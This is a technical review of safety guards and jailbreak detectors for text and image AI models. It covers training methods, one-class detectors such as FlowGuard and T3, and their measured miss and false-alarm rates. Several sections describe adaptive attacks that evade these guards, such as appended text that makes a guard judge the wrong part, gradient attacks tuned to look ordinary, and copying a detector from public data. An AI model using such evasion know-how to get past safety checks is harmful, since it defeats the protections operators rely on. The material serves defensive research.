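New training data should target the kind of unsafe example that the guard misses most often, because an informed adversary will choose that kind and a good average miss rate can hide it. Collecting more data in the old proportions does little for a rare kind. If a kind makes up 0.1% of the unsafe examples, another 500 drawn in the same proportions will include an average of 0.5 examples of it.

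A small test set can mislead a developer about which kinds the guard misses most often. Suppose a guard misses 10% of each of 20 kinds, and the test has ten examples per kind. There is a 77% chance that at least one kind will show a miss rate of 30% or more by luck. The developer would then collect data for a kind that is no weaker than the others, and a retest on new examples would probably show an improvement even if the new data did nothing. With 100 examples per kind, such a large error is very unlikely.

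A guard's average score can also rise while its score on one category of unsafe images falls. Piao and colleagues trained their guard, SafeGuard-VL, first to describe the unsafe parts of about 100,000 images and then, using reinforcement learning, to apply a written policy. The second stage raised overall F1 on UnsafeBench from 67.0 to 72.2 and the score for hateful images, the weakest category, from 33.8 to 50.6. But the score for images of illegal activity fell from 72.9 to 62.0. Some of that drop may come from false alarms, but if it comes mostly from misses, images of illegal activity would be easier to get past the guard after the second stage than before it.

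### Weighting the weakest kind more heavily

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a kind with a small share $p_k$ of the examples has little influence. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises the error on whichever kind the guard currently handles worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_k\; \ell_k(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the guard's parameters and $\ell_k$ is its average error on kind $k$. Switching abruptly from one kind to another would make training unstable, so the usual method gives each kind a weight $q_k$ and adjusts the weights gradually. After each round, the software updates them by

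$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k\, e^{\eta \ell_k}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta \ell_j}},$$

then trains the guard to minimise $\sum_k q_k \ell_k$. The number $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move.

Suppose ten kinds start with equal weights, the guard's error is 0.6 on one kind and 0.03 on each of the others, and $\eta$ is 1. Each round multiplies the high-error kind's weight, relative to the others, by about 1.8. If the errors didn't change, its share of the total weight would grow from 10% to 52% in four rounds. In practice the guard's error on that kind should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

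The method requires each example to be labelled by kind, and it can't give weight to a kind with no examples. If a kind has only ten examples, a large model can memorise them all. Its training error on them then drops to almost zero and the method shifts weight to other kinds, even though the guard still misses new content of this one. Calculating the weights from separate validation examples avoids this, but the developer has to collect those too. Weighting therefore works best once the developer has at least a moderate number of examples of each kind.

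### Fifty examples of a new kind

A simple guard may need very few. Zhao and colleagues built a text guard called Latent Guard from the internal vectors of an existing language model. It compares each request with the average of 100 harmful requests and the average of 100 harmless ones:

$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[\cos(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmless}})\big].$$

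$L$ is the number of layers, $h_l$ is the request's vector at layer $l$, and the two $\mu_l$ are the averages at that layer. A positive score means "unsafe".

Adding examples only changes an average, so the language model needs no retraining. If the developer adds 50 examples of a new kind to the 100 harmful ones, the harmful average moves a third of the way towards the new examples' average. If the new average vector is as long as the original and points 60 degrees away from it, the new kind's cosine similarity to the harmful average rises from 0.5 to 0.76, while the original kind's falls only from 1 to 0.94.

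On an OpenAI moderation dataset with eight categories, the version built on Qwen2-7B originally caught 20% to 51% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. After the addition, it caught 83% to 95%.

Part of that gain may come from the dataset's style. Most of its texts are not clear instructions, unlike the requests in the original averages, so any 50 of them would have exposed the guard to more of that style. Zhao and colleagues describe the addition only through one case, 50 texts about sexual content, so it is unclear whether every category got its own examples.

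Zhao and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate after the addition. The omission matters because a version built on Llama 2, tested on a different dataset before any addition, caught 73% of unsafe prompts but also flagged 65% of safe ones.

### Requests that are harmful only in combination

For some coverage gaps, there are hardly any examples to collect. *CrossGuard* (Zhang, Li and Lu, 2025; published at the ACL conference in July 2026) addresses requests whose text and image are each harmless but together express a harmful intent, as in the earlier rooftop picture example. Such pairs are hard to find online, and the existing benchmark, SIUO, has only 167, so the team generated new ones automatically in 14 categories of harm.

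CrossGuard is LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on 1,616 examples, which combine the generated pairs with three older types of unsafe content (harmful text, harmful pictures and pictures of harmful writing) and harmless questions about images. Training minimised the ordinary average error, so any improvement on the rare kind of example had to come from the data.

Training on the generated pairs cut the share of SIUO's requests that the guard missed from about 60% to 5.4%, or nine of 167. The margin of error on the 5.4% runs from about 3% to 10%, far too narrow to explain the drop. None of the training data came from SIUO, so the improvement extended beyond the examples the guard was trained on.

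CrossGuard's miss rate averaged 2.8% over five benchmarks. It was highest, at 7.2%, on VLGuard, even though some of CrossGuard's training examples came from VLGuard's training set. A guard can therefore still perform worst on inputs from a source it was trained on.

The harmless examples are less convincing. They all came from VQAv2, a collection of everyday questions about pictures, and Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms on MMBench, another set of ordinary picture questions. A guard that flagged everything except ordinary picture questions would have few misses and few false alarms in these tests. Nobody has shown that CrossGuard does this. A better test would pair the same pictures with harmless requests worded much like the harmful ones, such as a question about safety railings with the rooftop picture.

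### The same cases in new formats

A developer can also widen coverage by rewriting cases that the guard already handles. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from public text datasets and presented each as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and logs from one or more AI agents. They trained a small guard, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, to classify every version correctly and to give versions of the same case similar embeddings.

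The guard's F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were absent from training, with gains ranging from 18 to 61 points. On ordinary prompts and replies, it fell by only 0.35 points on average.

These gains are in recognizing the same case in different forms, since the rewriting adds no new kind of harm. A multimodal version could present the same request as typed text, a screenshot and a voice recording. That might help guards that handle text much better than images, though Pham and colleagues tested only text.

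### Training for policies that change

Training on new examples can make a guard overfit to the rules used to label them. Piao and colleagues compared two ways of training on the same images under five policies, numbered from 1 (most permissive) to 5 (strictest). They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given answer, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when their verdict is correct.

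The table shows each model's score on the policy it was trained on, followed by its average over the other four, which is calculated from the published scores. Scores are F1, except for policy 1, which permits everything and is scored by accuracy.

| Policy used in training | No safety training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (permits everything) | 47.5 / 49.8 | 100 / 0 | 50.0 / 48.1 |
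| 4 (close to common norms) | 70.9 / 43.9 | 73.7 / 44.2 | 75.2 / 43.7 |
| 5 (strictest) | 70.3 / 44.1 | 84.4 / 43.5 | 72.9 / 42.6 |

Reinforcement learning has a clear advantage only in the first row, the extreme case described earlier. In the other rows, the two methods score within a point of each other on unfamiliar policies, and neither noticeably outperforms the untrained model. Under policy 5, reinforcement learning also taught the model much less of the policy it was trained on. Reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities partly because it changes the model less.

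With only 62 pairs of images, small differences in the table mean little. The method's lead of almost 19 points over QwenGuard on UnsafeBench is stronger evidence for it, but better performance on unfamiliar images doesn't necessarily mean better performance on unfamiliar rules.

Piao and colleagues also edited unsafe training images, as they had for SafeEditBench, so that a model could no longer infer the label from the background. Reinforcement learning on the resulting pairs raised the overall score across the five policies from 45.6 to 49.4. The untrained model had scored 48.7, so most of the gain reversed a loss from the earlier training.

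### A narrow defence and its limits

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, October 2026) shows how well training can close a narrowly defined gap. The adversary adds text to a harmful request so that the guard judges the wrong part of its input. Kanwat grouped the possible additions into families by structure, then trained Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter text guard, on some families and held out others.

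The training target is the main idea. Because the software builds the altered examples, it knows where their parts begin and end. A frozen copy of the original guard, $f_0$, scores the whole text $c$ and each part $s$ separately, and the new guard learns to match the highest score:

$$\text{target}(c) = \max\Big(f_0(c),\; \max_{s} f_0(s)\Big).$$

Adding harmless text can't lower this target below the score of the harmful part alone. Including the whole text also lets the target capture harm that the original guard recognises only when the parts appear together. After training, the guard reads each input once, without splitting it.

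The training set had 16,250 examples, made up of 5,000 texts, each in one unaltered and two altered versions, and 1,250 harmless texts with a similar structure. One training run took about 17 minutes on a single graphics card. The table shows how much altered harmful content passed, counting only content that the guard had flagged before alteration. The ranges cover two training runs.

| Test | Before training | After training |
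|---|---|---|
| Families used in training | 69.4% | 0.7–1.4% |
| Families held out of training | 75.0% | 0.8–1.6% |
| Adaptive test, working through a fixed list of variants | 50 of 50 items | 4 of 50 |
| Adaptive test, guided by the guard's score | 50 of 50 items | 47 of 50 |

The wording in the first two rows did not appear in training, so the guard had not simply memorised the additions. Kanwat designed this test after seeing a first round of results, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than a test fixed in advance.

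In the last row, the tester could see the guard's score and try up to 300 versions of each item. In 34 of the 47 successes, the best version used an arrangement that appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 altered training examples. The altered examples were meant to fill a coverage gap, but they left this arrangement poorly covered, and an adversary who knew how the training set was made could have predicted that. More examples of the arrangement might help, but a simpler kind of alteration also succeeded on 26 of the 47 items.

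The trained guard still catches only about 47% of unaltered harmful content, almost the same as the original guard. Its training target comes from the original guard's scores, so it also misses the unaltered harmful content that the original missed.

### Over-blocking and wrong labels

New unsafe examples can teach a guard to flag harmless content that resembles them. Kanwat measured this on harmless texts with harmless additions. Training raised Shieldstral's false-alarm rate on these texts from 0.2% to 0.7%, but the same method raised the smallest Llama Guard 3's rate from 2.4% to 22.5%. Kanwat has no explanation for the difference. A developer therefore needs to repeat the false-alarm test for each guard, using harmless content that resembles the new examples. If those examples are images of weapons, the test could include images of museum exhibits and toys.

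The labels affect the result as much as the examples do. Kanwat also trained a version of Shieldstral on plain "safe" and "unsafe" labels instead of the original guard's scores. It caught 83–85% of unaltered harmful content, up from 47%, but flagged 13–15% of harmless content, up from about 6%. It also flagged only about 8% of texts whose harm was in the added part, apparently because training had taught it to disregard additions. The version trained on the highest score flagged all of these texts.

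Wrong labels do more damage under worst-group training. If 15% of the labels for one kind of example are wrong, even a perfect guard will appear to be wrong on 15% of them. Training would then give that kind more weight than a correctly labeled kind with a real error rate of 8%, and the guard would learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Before raising a kind's weight, a developer can have a second group of annotators relabel the examples with the largest errors. Some disagreements will remain because the policy is unclear, and clarifying it will help more than further training.

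### Handling and publishing harmful examples

Annotators who view the new examples may find the work distressing, and a leaked collection could cause harm directly. Some material, including images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess in most countries, so an ordinary developer can't collect it even to train a detector. Licences also limit reuse. Zhang and colleagues restrict their new data to non-commercial research, in line with the terms of its source datasets, so a company wanting to fill the same gap might have to create its own examples.

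Generated examples avoid some of these problems, but they cover only what the generator produces. To minimize new harmful material, Kanwat took the harmful requests from published benchmarks and wrote only eight one-line harmful texts, with no practical detail.

Publishing a dataset helps other developers fill the same gap, but it also shows adversaries which guards are likely to have that gap. Kanwat told the vendors of all five guards in the study about the weakness before publishing, then released the benchmark and trained defence without further delay because an informal description had been public since September.

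Whether publication helps depends on how many operators retrain and how many adversaries would have found the gap anyway. In the earlier example, 8.7% of an uninformed adversary's attempts succeed, compared with 60% of an informed one's. Suppose the published data cuts the informed adversary's rate to 15% against guards that retrain on it, while every adversary learns of the gap. If 90% of guards retrain and adversaries choose their targets at random, 19.5% of attempts will succeed overall. Publication then lowers the overall success rate only if more than about 21% of adversaries would have known of the gap without it. If only 70% of guards retrain, that threshold rises to about 39%, and it would be higher if adversaries sought out the guards that hadn't retrained.

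The owner of a dataset can improve these odds with a staged release, sharing the data with guard developers first and publishing it more widely once most of them have retrained. But outside researchers would have to wait longer to check the guards, and small operators who never hear of the early release would still be exposed when the data becomes public.

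## Detectors trained only on ordinary inputs

A developer can train a one-class detector only on ordinary inputs instead of filling coverage gaps one at a time. The detector learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags whatever looks different. Because it uses no unsafe training data, an adversary has none to study, and the developer doesn't have to gather or store harmful material.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that safety should be built on learning what safe inputs look like, because a list of known threats is never complete. They also argue that safe requests occupy a fairly compact region of embedding space, which an adversarial prompt has to leave to exploit a model's weaknesses. Their text guard, T3, learned that region from about 40,000 safe prompts. It embeds each new prompt with three public encoders, measures where the prompt lies relative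 to its nearest neighbours in each embedding space, and flags it if those measurements would be improbable for safe text.

With thresholds set to catch 95% of the harmful texts in a benchmark of offensive language, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts and the best competing guard flagged 75.2%. The test was easier for T3 than it looks, because the safe prompts came from the same collections as its training data, while the harmful texts were tweets. A detector that could only tell tweets from chatbot instructions would also have scored well. T3 also cut wrong refusals by 75% compared with traditional methods on a benchmark built to measure over-refusal, which is more encouraging.

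### Four numbers from three runs

Unlike T3, which handles only text, the FlowGuard detector (Yeon et al., ICML 2026) handles requests that combine text with an image. It is based on the assumption that the text and image in an ordinary request support each other, and that an attack tends to disrupt this relationship even when each looks harmless alone.

FlowGuard runs the protected model three times: on the text alone, on the image with a neutral instruction to describe it, and on both together. Each run gives a probability for every token that could begin the reply. Call these distributions $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{tv}$. FlowGuard reduces them to four numbers before the model writes anything:

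$$U_v = D(P_{tv}\,\|\,P_t), \qquad U_t = D(P_{tv}\,\|\,P_v),$$

$$R = 1 - \text{JSD}(P_t, P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t) + H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_{tv}).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the first distribution favours tokens that the second makes unlikely. A large $U_v$ therefore means the image dominates the combined result, and a large $U_t$ means the text does. $R$ measures agreement between the text and image runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so $S$ is the fall in uncertainty when the model gets both the image and the text.

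Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The text alone gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the image alone gives (0.8, 0.2), with 0.72 bits. The average is 0.60 bits. If the combined run gives (0.95, 0.05), its entropy is 0.29 bits and $S$ is about +0.31, because combining the text and image reduced the uncertainty. If it gives (0.5, 0.5), its entropy is 1 bit and $S$ is about −0.40, even though the text and image each favoured the first token.

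| Combined run | $U_v$ | $U_t$ | $R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.99 | +0.31 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.99 | −0.40 |

$R$ is the same in both rows because it doesn't use the combined run, so it is a poor signal by itself when the harm lies in the combination. On a benchmark of such requests, $R$ had an AUROC (which Fomin calls AUC) of about 0.32, while $S$ exceeded 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5.

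The four numbers go to an Isolation Forest, which Yeon and colleagues trained on 10,000 ordinary image-question pairs from VQAv2. The forest consists of 100 random trees. Each tree splits the training data again and again at random values of the four numbers. It takes many splits to separate a point in the crowded middle from the rest, but only a few to separate an outlying one. The anomaly score is

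$$s = 2^{-h/c},$$

where $h$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate the input and $c$ is the average for a random tree of that size. FlowGuard flags inputs that score above 0.5, the value at which $h$ equals $c$. An input that takes half as many splits scores 0.71.

FlowGuard needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can also protect a commercial model that returns the probabilities of its most likely tokens. The check takes about 1.3 seconds per request, compared with 2.3 for Llama Guard 4.

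### Results on unseen attacks

The drop in attack success mentioned earlier, from over 90% to under 15%, combines results from different kinds of attack. The table shows ranges across three benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Part of the request that carries the attack | Success without FlowGuard | Success with FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 48–58% | 9–14% |
| Image only | 50–85% | 6–8% |
| Text and image together | 84–96% | 8–9% |

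FlowGuard does best where an image is involved, as its design would suggest, and Yeon and colleagues recommend adding a separate defence for text.

FlowGuard lowered accuracy on three sets of harmless image questions by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and its reported false-alarm rate was also 2.4%. Both figures can be right only if the model would have answered almost every blocked question correctly. The model's accuracy without FlowGuard averaged 73%, so if the blocked questions were typical, the false-alarm rate was a little over 3%. The results for different thresholds are also slightly inconsistent. A stricter threshold, with 5.2% false alarms, let 9.5% of attacks succeed, compared with 8.2% at the default threshold, but making the threshold stricter on the same scores can't cause more missed attacks. The difference is small, and separate training runs might explain it.

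Yeon and colleagues also trained a supervised detector on the same four numbers, using attacks from one benchmark, MM-SafetyBench. The table shows AUROC on that benchmark and two others.

| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | VLSafe | VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.982 | 0.612 | 0.558 |
| Isolation Forest (FlowGuard) | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.885 |
| Autoencoder, one-class | 0.785 | 0.634 | 0.605 |
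| Support vector machine, one-class | 0.742 | 0.591 | 0.545 |

The supervised network was nearly perfect on the attacks it had trained on and little better than guessing on the rest. A network trained on several sources of attack would have been a stronger baseline. The detectors in the bottom two rows trained without unsafe examples but did about as badly as the supervised network on the unfamiliar benchmarks, so leaving out unsafe examples isn't enough to make a detector general.

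### When the tester knows about FlowGuard

In the first of two adaptive tests, the tester knew the whole design and had access to the model's gradients. The tester tried to get a harmful reply while keeping the four numbers close to their values for ordinary inputs, and varied the weight given to the second aim.

| Weight on looking ordinary | Attempts that drew a harmful reply | Average anomaly score | AUROC |
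|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| Low | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| Medium | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| High | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

AUROC stayed at or above 0.78 until the attack itself failed. Yeon and colleagues conclude that an adversary cannot both succeed and evade detection.

The medium setting makes that conclusion less certain. An operator needs to know how many attacks FlowGuard catches at a false-alarm rate that users will tolerate, which AUROC doesn't measure. If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.78 would mean catching about 19% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, or 29% at a rate of 5%. At the 2.4% rate, if FlowGuard missed successful and failed attempts equally often, about 34% of all attempts would get past it and draw a harmful reply.

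That estimate may be too pessimistic. For the average AUROC of 0.942 in the ordinary tests, the same formula gives a detection rate of only 60%, but FlowGuard stopped about nine in ten of the strongest attacks. A detector with an AUROC of 0.78 can catch at most 80% of attacks at a 2.4% false alarm rate, which would leave about 8% of attempts successful. The plausible range is therefore wide, and Yeon and colleagues don't report the share of attempts that FlowGuard flagged.

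The tester also used a stand-in for the forest's score, because the forest has no gradient. A search that uses the score itself might do better. The medium and high weights differ by a factor of ten, so a weight between them might also do better.

The second test used 200 harmful requests whose text and image both pushed the model towards the same first token. Of these, 86.4% succeeded without a defence and 11.2% succeeded with FlowGuard. Average $S$ was −0.31, compared with +0.42 for harmless requests, because the text and image agreed on the most likely token but not on the rest of the distribution. This shows that agreement on the first token is usually not enough to fool FlowGuard. But the test was less demanding than the first, because the tester altered the text and the image separately and didn't try to control the four numbers.

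### Unusual but harmless

A one-class detector measures how unusual an input is, and many harmless inputs are unusual. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines this problem in JailDAM, an earlier one-class detector that uses CLIP embeddings. JailDAM is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, and its score is the reconstruction error.

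JailDAM's AUROC was 0.913 in its original setting. It fell to 0.706 when the researchers added harmless inputs from unfamiliar fields, such as questions about medical scans. The detector still caught 95% of attacks, down from 98%, but the number of false flags for every 100 correct ones rose from 5 to 76. Part of that rise occurred because the second test had more harmless inputs. But AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmless inputs to attacks, so it fell because JailDAM gave many of the unfamiliar harmless inputs scores like those of attacks.

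The paper's remedy is to use unsafe examples after all and compare two distances:

$$s(x) = d(x, \text{ordinary examples}) - d(x, \text{unsafe examples}).$$

An input far from both groups then no longer gets a high score just for being far from the first. Applying this principle to JailDAM raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 on a mixed benchmark. The catch rate rose from 71% to 93%, but the false-alarm rate fell only from 27% to 24%. The change also makes knowledge of the unsafe training distribution useful to an adversary again. Two new detectors built on the same principle failed on harmful requests spread over several conversation turns until the researchers added five to ten such examples.

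*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result for another one-class autoencoder, which scored harmless prompts on unfamiliar subjects about the same as those on familiar subjects, and well below attacks, across three vision-language models. Adding unsafe examples to the training data did not consistently improve results.

The choice of embeddings may explain the disagreement. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many outlier detectors on image classifiers. Which ones worked best depended on the geometry of the classifier's embeddings and on how far the new inputs differed from the training data. If guardrails behave the same way, an operator who changes the encoder would also have to choose and test the detector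 again.

An average false-alarm rate can hide this problem, as with the scanned forms that Nemotron 3.5 wrongly flags. If 1% of harmless requests contain medical scans, and a detector flags 60% of those and 2% of the other harmless requests, its overall false-alarm rate is only 2.6%. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that FlowGuard may flag rare but legitimate inputs, and advise operators to train it on varied data and check its false alarms.

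### Knowing what counts as ordinary

An adversary facing a one-class detector can study the ordinary examples it was trained on, since there are no unsafe training examples to search for gaps. FlowGuard's training examples are easy to get because they come from VQAv2, which is public. Few are needed, since the forest reaches an AUROC of 0.865 with 100 training pairs and 0.942 with 2,000, after which more data adds almost nothing. Anyone who can run the protected model could train a close copy of the detector on a different sample from VQAv2, because that sample ($\hat{D}$ in Biggio and Roli's notation) would be nearly as good as the original training data ($D$).

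An operator could instead train on private traffic, which would match real use better and leave outsiders with only a rough idea of the training data. But the operator would have to keep harmful requests out of the training sample, or the detector would learn to treat them as ordinary.

One-class training also doesn't use the operator's content policy. Two operators with different rules would get the same verdicts from the same detector, and neither would learn which rule a flagged request had broken. Forbidden content can pass if its form is ordinary. For example, the detector could pass a photograph of a banned product with a question about how to buy it, because the picture and the question fit together.

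FlowGuard's results are better than this argument would predict. Its highest AUROC, about 0.97, was for undisguised harmful requests. But those requests may differ in style from VQAv2's short questions about photographs, so FlowGuard may have partly detected an unfamiliar style. Its low false-alarm rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

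### A check on the embedding that steers a picture

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for text-to-image models. It also looks for abnormal embeddings, but it is supervised. It was trained on about 80% of a dataset of 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 adversarial prompts.

In Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, a CLIP text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors that guide image generation. Qi and colleagues found that the vector for the end-of-prompt token gathers information from all the other tokens. SafeGuider feeds this one vector of 768 numbers to a three-layer network that returns a safety score.

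If the score is 0.5 or lower, SafeGuider searches for words to remove instead of refusing the request. The remaining prompt must score at least 0.8, and its end vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. The generator then draws a picture from the remaining words, so a user whose harmless prompt is flagged still gets a picture. Some harmful content still gets through. Across six sets of adversarial prompts, the full system removed 82% to 93% of explicit content.

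At most 5.48% of adversarial prompts passed the initial check in any test set, including sets from sources not used in training. The false-alarm rate was 0.70% on captions from the training source and 0.15% on captions from another source. These false-alarm rates may not hold for real users, because captions describe existing photographs, while people often ask image generators for a particular artistic style. Some of the adversarial prompts contain such requests, so the network could have learned to associate style requests with harm.

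Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider against an adaptive adversary with full knowledge of the generator and the detector. They report the share of attempts that both pass the check and produce harmful output, a figure missing from FlowGuard's test. It was 87.22% without SafeGuider, 0.46% with it, and at most 1.84% after the adversary adapted. When the tester aimed only to pass the check, 7.34% of prompts passed, but only 13% of those produced an explicit picture.

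A plausible reason for this trade-off is that SafeGuider's detector checks one of the vectors the generator uses to make the picture, so a change that makes the vector look harmless tends to make the picture harmless too. A separate guard with its own encoder lacks this link, because an input can mislead the guard without changing how the main model interprets it. The link is incomplete even in SafeGuider, because the generator uses all the vectors and the detector checks only one.

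The rate could be higher than 1.84%. In another test set, 5.48% of prompts passed the check with no adaptation, although that figure counts every prompt that passed, regardless of the picture it produced. The tester also adapted an existing method that had supplied 2,000 of the adversarial prompts in SafeGuider's dataset, most of them used for training. An adversary who knew the training data would have reason to choose a method missing from it.
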